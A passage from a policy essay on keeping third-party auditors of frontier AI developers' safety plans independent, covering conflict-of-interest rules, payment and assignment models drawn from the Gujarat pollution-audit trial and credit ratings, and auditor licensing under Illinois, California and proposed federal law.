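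Non-audit services create a second problem. An auditor who designed part of a safety plan has to criticise their own work to find fault with it, and may miss the same gap twice. US securities regulators treat this as a threat to independence even if the auditor did the earlier work for free.

The line between criticizing a safety plan and helping to design it is hard to draw. An Illinois auditor who recommends improvements one year may have to judge the next year whether they work. In accounting, an auditor can recommend a change, but the client's managers decide whether to adopt it and carry it out themselves. An AI auditor could likewise tell a developer that its threshold for weapons risk is too vague to test, but if the auditor wrote the new threshold, someone else should do the next audit.

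### People who move, future access and friends

Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a senior financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. This stops a company from hiring its auditor into a senior job and soon after being audited by that person's old colleagues. US rules also bar someone who leaves a company for its audit firm from helping to audit any period in which they worked at the company.

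Auditors can also grow too close to a client without changing jobs. In the United States, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work must leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five, but the company may keep the same firm indefinitely. The Digital Services Act requires a new auditing organisation after 10 years but sets no limit for individuals.

Familiarity is a particular danger for embedded evaluators, who may share an office with the people they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce it, and disclosing financial, professional and personal conflicts. Five years may be too long between rotations, since an embedded evaluator can spend more time with a developer's staff in a few months than a visiting partner does in several annual audits. But evaluators need time to learn how a developer's systems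 fit together, and some of that knowledge is lost at each handover.

Dependence on future access has no close parallel in finance, where the law entitles an auditor to see the books. Evaluation organisations often rely on a developer's goodwill for early or unusually deep access to its models. An organisation that offends the developer can lose that access, and then the research that attracts its staff and donors. Brundage and colleagues mention the fear of losing access alongside the fear of losing future work. The Illinois Act does not guarantee access after the audit ends.

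A developer can also limit independence during the audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that excessive control over evaluators' access, notes or records could damage the assessment's independence or credibility. The Illinois General Assembly allows limits on note-taking that carry this risk, because auditors who have to ask the developer for their own notes are in a weak position to challenge the developer.

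Reliance on donors may also weaken an evaluator's independence. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, philanthropy has helped to pay for outside assessments but remains unpredictable and insufficient. For a small evaluator, one donor may therefore be as hard to replace as an accounting firm's biggest client. Some donors also invest in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

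US accounting rules on independence cover an auditor's spouse, dependants, some other relatives and business relationships with the client, but not friendships or shared beliefs. People in AI safety often know one another from earlier jobs, conferences and online forums. Shared beliefs can bias an auditor for or against a developer, since an admirer may overlook faults and someone convinced that the developer is reckless may be too quick to find them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats political and ideological conflicts separately from financial independence. That seems right, because auditors can remove a financial conflict by selling their shares but have no similar way to remove their beliefs. The practical answer is to choose an audit team whose members disagree about AI.

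### What the evaluators propose

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its invitation to the forum's public launch in San Diego. The forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations.

Brundage and colleagues describe several of the standard's terms. Payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators must also be free to choose the metrics, methods and criteria for success, so that they do more than confirm tests the developer selected. The standard also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, what it examined, and any limits on access or publication.

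This last group of terms matters because contracts between evaluators and developers are usually secret. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to a set of evaluation projects, several of them in Africa, and judged independence from outward signs because the contracts were not public. It also found that the standard fitted some projects imperfectly, because AEF-1 was designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems. An audit of a safety plan would also fit imperfectly, because it examines a company as well as its models.

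The people who wrote AEF-1 are largely the people it governs. Its 26 authors include Beth Barnes of METR and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, and at least 11 of them also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.). They know which conditions developers resist, but also have an interest in a standard that their own organisations can meet.

Beyond disclosure, *Frontier AI Auditing* says audit firms should avoid relying on any one client for a material part of their revenue and should keep audits strictly apart from consulting. It also says a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and should disclose indirect holdings. Other team members may own shares in the company but must disclose them. An expert with private shares they cannot sell could therefore test the classifiers but not lead the audit.

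The paper proposes something similar for people who recently left a developer. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, they could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. The audit team should justify any such exception and disclose it prominently.

Brundage and colleagues admit that a lead auditor with no conflicts of interest might lead in name only, while a subcontractor with conflicts does all the real work. They suggest requiring the lead to sign the findings, and cite research finding that signatures improved the results of British financial audits. Illinois already requires a signature. Signing gives the lead a personal reason to check the subcontractor's work, but only a lead with enough technical knowledge can check it.

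The proposal's ban on holding shares covers only the company under audit, not its competitors. A former OpenAI employee with OpenAI shares could therefore lead an audit of Anthropic, and might profit from a harsh report. Disclosing the shares would alert readers, but barring shareholders in a company from leading audits of its direct competitors would be safer.

### Six hard cases

The table applies three tests to six possible auditors. Only the Illinois test governs audits of safety plans, so the other two columns show what would happen if a legislator applied Article 37(3) or AEF-1 to them. The AEF-1 column uses the terms that Brundage and colleagues describe.

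| Case | Illinois Act | Digital Services Act | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead auditor is a former employee who still holds private shares | Passes with disclosure, unless the auditor works alone | Probably fails | Passes with disclosure |
| The firm helped to write the safety plan eight months ago | Passes | Fails | Passes with disclosure |
| A non-profit uses the developer's models free of charge but takes no fee | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes with disclosure |
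| The evaluator's main donor has invested in the developer | Passes | Unclear | Passes with disclosure |
| The lead auditor has accepted a job at the developer | Passes with disclosure | Probably fails | Passes with disclosure |
| A consultancy runs a joint business with the developer | Unclear | Unclear | Passes with disclosure |

The Illinois ban seems to apply only to the auditing organisation, so a former employee with private shares in the developer need only disclose the shares when working for an audit firm of 20 people. If the same person works alone, they are the organisation, and the shares disqualify them. This difference makes little sense, because the temptation is the same either way. Article 37(3) also applies to organisations, but its general requirement of freedom from conflicts would probably rule out a firm whose lead auditor could profit from the result. Brundage and colleagues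 have the best answer, which is to let this person advise the audit team but not lead it.

The firm that helped to write the plan would pass in Illinois once the developer had paid the firm's bill, because the Act has no rule against auditors reviewing their own work. It would fail the European test because only eight months have passed, not the required 12. After 13 months it would meet that condition even if the plan had not changed, and only the general ban on conflicts could then exclude it. Elapsed time is a poor measure of whether the firm would be reviewing its own work, so it would be better to bar the firm for as long as the plan contains substantial passages it wrote.

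METR's arrangement, in which developers give it free use of their models but pay no fee, does better. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary of the bill before it became law, the ban on financial interests excepts payment for the audit itself. If cash is acceptable, free access that the auditor needs for the work should be too, even though it could be considered a financial interest, particularly if it is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Free use for the auditor's unrelated research is harder to defend, since it looks more like a gift. Under AEF-1, the auditor would probably have to disclose both kinds of free use as forms of dependence.

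METR would probably pass all three tests, but none of them addresses its main vulnerability, which is that the developer can later withdraw access. A contract could reduce that threat by guaranteeing access for a fixed period after the report, regardless of its findings.

The donor case shows a weakness in Illinois's disclosure rules. Suppose a donor supplies 40 percent of an evaluator's budget and owns 3 percent of the developer. The evaluator and the developer have no stake in each other, so the ban does not apply. The audit report must list conflicts of interest among the personnel involved, but donors may not count as personnel. Another section of the Act requires a privately held developer to tell a state agency who owns 5 percent or more of it, but this donor owns less. A reader of the report might therefore never learn of the connection. Under the European test, someone must judge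 whether the donor's investment gives the auditing organisation a conflict of interest. AEF-1 is stricter than Illinois here because it requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

Even with full disclosure, readers would have to guess how much the connection matters. It matters less if the donor has paid for several years in advance and has no say over individual projects. Disclosure rules should require those details as well as the donor's name.

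An auditor who has accepted a job at the developer is the easiest case to decide, although two of the tests would let the audit go ahead. In Illinois the auditor could sign the report the week before starting the new job, as long as the report disclosed the job. Accountants' rules are much stricter and require an audit team member who is negotiating for a job with the client to tell their firm and leave the audit. The European test would probably also remove the auditor because it requires objectivity, but Article 37(3) does not mention future employment. Disclosure is a poor remedy when the firm can replace one person and have a colleague recheck their work.

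The consultancy could be Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. If Illinois's ban on financial interests exempts only payment for the audit, it may cover profits from the joint business, though a court could read "financial interest" as meaning only shares and loans. The Digital Services Act's 12-month condition would not exclude Accenture, because installing Claude for other companies is neither a service to Anthropic nor clearly related to a safety audit. The Act's general ban on conflicts of interest might still exclude it. Andersen's example favours exclusion, because a partner who criticised Anthropic's safeguards could damage a business much larger than the audit. The case for exclusion is weaker if the joint business earns very little, so the law should set an earnings threshold.

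Illinois is strict about stakes between organisations and lenient about individuals. Article 37(3) could cover most of the hard cases, but only if someone has the authority to interpret "conflicts of interest" and uses it. AEF-1 would reject none of the six. That suits a standard for evaluations, where a reader can discount one result and look for another, but an official who receives a single audit report each year can't do that.

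### Whether strict rules leave enough auditors

The main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude most of the people who can do the work. NetChoice already complains that there are no certified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues accept that excluding everyone with shares could leave too few. Suppose 200 people are qualified, about as many as signed the letter on standards for independent evaluators. If strict rules excluded two-thirds of them, the remaining 67 could not supply the 72 person-years that thorough assessments of twelve developers might take each year. The two-thirds is an assumption, since nobody seems to have counted how many potential auditors hold shares or have recently worked for a developer.

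One reply is that the strictest rules need to cover only the lead auditor. Twelve developers need at most twelve leads, and most people with conflicts could still work in other roles. Another is that a conflict with one developer does not disqualify someone from auditing the others. A former Google DeepMind engineer could work on an audit of OpenAI, provided they hold no shares in Google's parent company. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics, including graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills but no ties to the industry. Some would still hope for jobs at the developers, so they would need cooling-off rules too.

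These replies do not fully answer the objection. Whoever leads an audit of a plan's adequacy must understand frontier models, and people who do are the most likely to own shares in a developer or have former colleagues there. Universities could supply some leads, but few academics have seen from the inside how a frontier developer works.

The objection is strongest against long cooling-off periods and against barring everyone on the team from owning shares. It is weak against the other rules. Banning contingent fees excludes nobody, and barring a firm from auditing a plan it wrote excludes it from only one client. Barring someone who has accepted a job at a developer excludes a person who will soon be unavailable anyway.

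The shortage of auditors without conflicts also depends partly on the rules, because people have little reason to avoid conflicts that carry no penalty. Someone who leaves a developer at the end of 2026 will have been gone a year when the first Illinois audits begin in January 2028. If legislators announced a one-year cooling-off period now, that person could plan for it and sell any shares when a buyer appeared.

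## Who should choose and pay the auditor

Illinois bans contingent fees, but a developer that dislikes its auditor's report can probably still hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has an incentive to write a report the developer will like.

### What a renewal is worth

This incentive can be strong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, and the developer has a 90 percent chance of renewing the contract each year. The expected number of further years is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on, which adds up to 9, so the auditor can expect $9 million in future fees.

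If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next renewal to 50 percent, and the chance returns to 90 percent once the contract is renewed, the auditor's expected future fees are 0.5 × ($1 million + $9 million), or $5 million, down from $9 million. The harsh report costs the auditor about $4 million, even though no contract tied payment to its conclusion.

A legislature could try to offset this with a penalty for false reports. If officials detect one false report in ten, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to outweigh the $4 million. A small audit firm could not pay that, and raising a penalty above what a firm owns adds little deterrence. The audit clause that California dropped from SB 53 would have fined auditors up to $10,000.

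The figures depend on how badly the developer takes the report:

| Chance of renewal after a harsh report | Cost of candour | Penalty needed at 10% detection | Penalty needed at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| 0% | $9 million | $90 million | $45 million |

These figures do not discount future income. An auditor who values next year's money 10 percent less than this year's would lose about $2 million in the middle case, still twice the annual fee.

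Real auditors also care about their reputations and their own standards, and some developers may value candour. Anthropic kept working with METR after METR publicly disagreed with it. But METR charges no fee, and one developer's response is weak evidence of how others would react.

If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, and ignores whether the developer liked the last report, a harsh report does not affect the auditor's chance of further work, so the auditor loses nothing by being candid. Changing only who pays does much less. If a fund pays the $1 million but the developer still chooses the auditor, the auditor still has $4 million to lose.

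### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1995, farmers there sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring yearly outside audits of highly polluting plants, and the plants hired and paid the auditors.

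The court took the risk of bias into account. The state's pollution regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could bar those that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These safeguards, which resemble many now proposed for AI, failed. Auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the samples cost more than that, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

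Four economists then worked with the regulator to test a different system. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a randomised trial that covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

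- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. Plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
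- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants in the control group, without warning the auditors that they might. They could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

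Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Their readings for airborne particles were especially suspicious. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants complied and that 73 percent were just below the limit. The re-checks found 59 percent above the limit and only 19 percent just below it. A narrow pass was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very good result.

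The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from roughly 29 percent of readings to 5 percent. It probably did not merely attract more honest auditors, because several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, the treated plants were also polluting less than the control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

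Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters the most to fear. The estimated fall in pollution is also affected by a few extreme readings in the control group. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

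The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. With a central fee but no assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. With re-checks alone, auditors known for leniency would still win business, and with assignment alone, a plant could bribe its auditor. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, because the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped when this pay began. But it began at every treated plant at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

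Gujarat later adopted only part of the package, so the experiment never tested the system the state now uses. The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, and the regulator introduced random assignment and preset fees in 2015, once the court agreed. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* credits the trial with prompting this change. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports themselves, and nobody was re-checking readings at the plants. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but did not change their rules.

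### Factory audits and credit ratings

Most studies of other industries have found similar results, though none provides evidence as strong as the Gujarat trial. Clothing and electronics brands, for example, send auditors to their suppliers to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and similar violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did (5.9 rather than 6.5).

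Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the gap. But the payer was not randomly assigned, and without re-checks we cannot tell which reports were more accurate.

The effect is also much smaller than in Gujarat. A likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit had less power over the auditor's future work. This fits the idea that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, but the two settings differ in too many ways to prove it.

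Training and previous visits to the factory, as well as who paid, influenced what auditors found. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4 percent fewer violations. Paying auditors from a neutral source would not make up for poor training or repeated audits by the same person.

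Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

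They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that two teams at one rating agency judged the same kind of complex debt differently. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies had to collect payment upfront. Like a ban on contingent fees, this stops a client from withholding money after an unwelcome result, but the client can still take its next bond to another agency.

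### Assignment by a regulator

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay AI auditors but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. In the option closest to the Gujarat trial, a regulator keeps a list of qualified auditors and assigns one to each developer.

If officials assigned auditors, they and the politicians who appoint them would gain influence. A government could send the harshest auditor on the list to a developer it disliked and the most lenient to one it favored. Auditors would also want to please the officials who assign their work, and those officials may prefer a tough report or one that avoids controversy. Choosing auditors by lottery removes most of this discretion, although somebody still has to decide who is on the list.

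Developers would need some right to object to an auditor, for example one who owns shares in a competitor. But if they can object without giving a reason, auditors again have an incentive to please them. With only four auditors on the list, a developer that could reject one each year could permanently keep out the harshest. The regulator should therefore require a reason and decide whether it is good enough.

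A regulator that assigns auditors probably also has to set their fees, since a developer cannot bargain with an auditor it must accept. The Gujarat researchers could use a flat fee because most of the plants were textile factories with similar costs. Frontier developers differ more in how many models and products they have, so a flat fee that pays for a thorough audit of one company could pay for only a hurried audit of another. A daily fee would fit better, with the regulator approving the work plan in advance.

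### A levy on developers

Developers could instead pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the auditors. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a version of this in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors after a set period with one company.

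Even $10 million would probably be enough. If a thorough assessment of one developer takes about six person-years, the fund would have more than $1.6 million for each person-year. The shortage of qualified people would limit the work long before the money ran out.

Under a levy on capital spending, a company that builds its own data centres would pay far more than one that rents the same computing power, because rent is not usually a capital cost. A levy based on the computing power a developer uses for training would be fairer.

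Whoever runs the fund gains the most influence. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could convene the founding members and provide the first money. That would help the fund start quickly, but the forum belongs to the companies that the fund's assessors would examine, and those companies might shape the rules on who qualifies. A voluntary contributor could also threaten to leave after a bad report. If six companies contributed equally, one departure would cut the budget by a sixth, so the developers together would regain some of the power that each had lost. A mandatory levy would remove that threat, and a limit on industry seats would reduce the companies' control over the rules.

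### Payment by insurers or customers

Koivula and Tlaie base their model on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a brewery boiler explosion killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion wants to know whether the boiler is sound. Brundage and colleagues see the same advantage for AI, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk.

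Insurers would gain power over developers through the price and conditions of cover. However, they would care about accuracy only for the losses they insure. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $500 million of damage or $20 billion. It therefore has little reason to pay someone to audit the risk of the catastrophes that safety plans are meant to prevent. Insurers also learn from past claims, and there are almost no claims from such catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI is harder to insure than cars because its risks are global, and argue that strong liability laws would have to come first.

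Large customers, such as hospitals and banks, could also pay for audits, since they want to know whether a product is reliable, much as the brands want to know about their factories. But each would prefer that another customer paid, and none would suffer most of the harm if a stranger used the model to make a weapon. Insurers and customers are therefore better suited to paying for audits of everyday failures than for audits of catastrophic risk.

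### Donations and public budgets

Philanthropy, which already pays for METR's work, frees the auditor from relying on the developer's fees, but a small number of donors can then decide which risks get attention and which organisations survive. Donors could also stop paying when their interests change, while the law would still require an audit every year.

A public budget would give legislators that influence over auditors. Unlike donors, legislators answer to voters, but they could cut the budget after a report that embarrassed an ally or a large employer. It also seems unfair to make taxpayers pay for audits that developers can easily afford. Public funding is easier to justify for training auditors and researching audit methods, which benefit more than one company.

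Even when a donor or government pays the auditor, the developer can still choose who audits it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, still decided whether to give METR access. This leaves the auditor with an incentive to please the developer so that it will be chosen again. To remove that incentive, the donor or government would also have to choose the auditor.

### Choice by a board committee

The smallest change would be to have a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, instead of the developer's managers. American listed companies already use audit committees to appoint their financial auditors. The companies that signed the White House Accord promised a board committee of some kind, and a developer could give that committee this task without a new law.

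If directors chose the auditor, they would gain influence over managers, who could no longer dismiss an auditor for criticising their decisions. But directors have duties to the company and may own shares in it. They also rely on managers to tell them how the audit went, and managers may call an auditor slow and difficult because the auditor asked good questions.

If the committee raises the chance of renewal after a harsh report from 50 to 80 percent, the cost of candour in the earlier example falls from $4 million to $1 million. To lower it further, the committee could appoint the auditor for a single three-year term that the company cannot extend and cannot end early without a serious reason. The auditor would then have no renewal to lose, but it would still want work from other developers, who would have read its reports.

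### How far the Gujarat result carries over

The most useful lesson from Gujarat for AI is that the same auditor can report differently when someone other than the audited company assigns and checks the work. The size of the improvement is much less likely to carry over.

Auditing in Gujarat had a lot of room to improve, since some auditors were apparently inventing their readings. There is no evidence that AI evaluators do this, and several have published criticism of the companies they examined. A biased auditor of an AI developer would be more likely to leave out a question or soften a judgement, which is also harder to detect than an invented reading.

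Re-checks worked in Gujarat because an engineer could repeat a pollution reading with the same method a few days later. Many questions in a compliance audit can also be re-checked, such as whether a developer ran a test before release or approved each exempt user. A second auditor could check a random sample of them against the records. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate. Paying auditors to match a second opinion on that would encourage them to guess what the other expert will say, and an auditor who had noticed an unusual danger would lose money by reporting it. Pay for accuracy should therefore be limited to factual findings, and any ban on contingent fees would need to allow it.

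The number of auditors is a bigger difference. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms were working for the plants, and more of them volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. A frontier developer might have only four suitable auditors, two of them with conflicts of interest. A lottery between the other two would prevent the developer from choosing, but both would expect to audit that developer again within a few years. Assigning auditors also does not remove their other ties to the developer, so rules on conflicts of interest are still needed.

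Duflo and colleagues suggest that one advantage of a market with few auditors is that each has more reason to protect its reputation, but they add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as an AI auditor would. A three-year assignment would spread that learning time over three audits. But with only four auditors, each would soon have worked for every developer, even if none could serve the same developer twice in a row.

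Assigning auditors also does nothing about companies that skip the audit. In each year of the trial, about 30 percent of the plants submitted no report, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. The new system did not significantly change that share. With only six to twelve frontier developers, a missing report would be easy to notice, but the state would still have to act on it. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas the largest penalty in Illinois is $3 million, at most 0.6 percent of annual revenue for any company the audit requirement covers.

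## Licensing auditors and inspecting their work

In Gujarat, official approval of auditors did little good while nobody re-checked their readings. Legislators who want reliable AI audits therefore have to decide both how auditors qualify and who checks their work afterwards.

Auditors can qualify in three main ways. They can meet a statutory test, such as the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires, without any official checking them in advance. They can join a public register, which requires them to tell the state who they are and how they work, and the state can remove them from it. Or they can get a licence from an official, who examines applicants, rejects those who fall short, and can withdraw the licence later.

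Suppose three people with no experience of AI set up an audit firm. In Illinois, a developer could hire them and would have to defend the choice only if the attorney general sued. Under a registration system, they would fill in a form, pay a fee and receive a number, which might make them look more respectable. Under a licensing system, an official would ask how they planned to test a model's safeguards and, ideally, reject them.

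### California's register

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under the first, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Any person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI for someone else can apply to register. Applicants list the California laws they audit under and any accreditations they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words, and supply a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards they apply and give the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The law does not require the agency to test an applicant's competence, and the agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

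The law's main value is in the duties that follow registration, especially its conflict rules:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any control or process it materially designed for the company.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.
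- A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material involvement in the subject of the audit.

These rules handle several of the hard cases better than Illinois's do. A firm that wrote part of a safety plan could not audit that part, however long ago it did the work. An auditor who had accepted a job at the developer would have to leave the audit. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is plainly a business tie, so the only question would be whether people would reasonably expect it to impair Accenture's independence. It is less clear whether the rules cover a lead auditor who personally owns shares in the developer, because the first rule covers ties of "the auditor", which usually means the firm.

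The legislature also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans job talks only during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating the day after it ends.

A licensed accountant or accounting firm satisfies the conflict-of-interest rules by following the profession's existing standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the state's Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. This avoids duplicate rules, but the board has no particular expertise in frontier AI.

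For everyone else, the agency may investigate when it receives a complaint. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. The law itself sets no fines and creates no inspection programme, so enforcement depends on someone noticing and reporting bad work. The people best placed to do so are the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation, and the developer, which has little reason to complain about a lenient report.

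The register may also leave out many audits of safety plans. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether Anthropic followed the plan it publishes under SB 53 would seem to qualify, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their plans. A review of Anthropic's voluntary policy or an opinion on whether a plan is adequate might not qualify. An audit of a San Francisco company under Illinois law might also fall outside the law, since auditors list the California laws they work under when they register.

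### California's verification organisations

The second law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a designation that is closer to a licence, but auditors can practise without it. The Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), meaning that they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The law's definition of an auditor includes universities and non-profits as well as companies.

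The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept a contingent fee. AB 1405 does not explicitly ban contingent fees, though its general independence rule would probably prohibit them.

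A designated IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in its governance or funding that affects its independence. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must address poor work, false statements, conflicts of interest, missing records, doubts about integrity and cybersecurity lapses.

No developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The law gives developers little legal reason to hire one, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

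An earlier version of the bill would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved body had certified its model. The next version replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Legislators later dropped the presumption too. Removing it protects victims when a certificate was issued carelessly, but it also leaves approved bodies with few customers until another law requires audits.

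Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects that to happen. She sees the two laws as a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements (MLex, 2026).

McNerney's office says SB 813 puts into law a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI, whose 2025 report favoured third-party evaluation. *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the panel's report. SB 813 leaves much of the detailed work to working groups that the agency must convene. An earlier version would have given it to a standards commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety.

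### The licence in the FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would require a licence for some audits. Its main authors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, first published the idea in June 2026 in a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have had the director of CAISI license IVOs and required every large frontier developer to retain one. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan then divided most of the package into 11 bills and introduced the safety rules separately, as the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

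The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit. Large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their safety plans. The auditor would not need a licence but would have to meet nearly the same test as in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their plans, governance and safeguards are adequate.

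Because of the revenue condition, a company that had raised $30 billion from investors and spent it on training, but had sold little, would need the compliance audit but not the adequacy assessment, even if its model were among the most dangerous.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would issue the licences. Applicants would submit a plan covering their methods, staff qualifications, any subcontractors, and how they would keep up with changes in technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that an applicant is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry", a broader condition than independence from one client. But developers would hire the IVOs, and the bill does not explain how a specialist whose whole income comes from AI companies could meet this condition, so the regulations would have to do so.

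IVOs would assess developers continuously and report at least every six months. The lead assessor would sign each report and certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before officials saw it.

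The bill also defines adequate safeguards, which most other laws avoid doing. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with $200 billion of expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion. Many people would find that chance unacceptable. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which requires economists and gives the developer a reason to supply generous forecasts.

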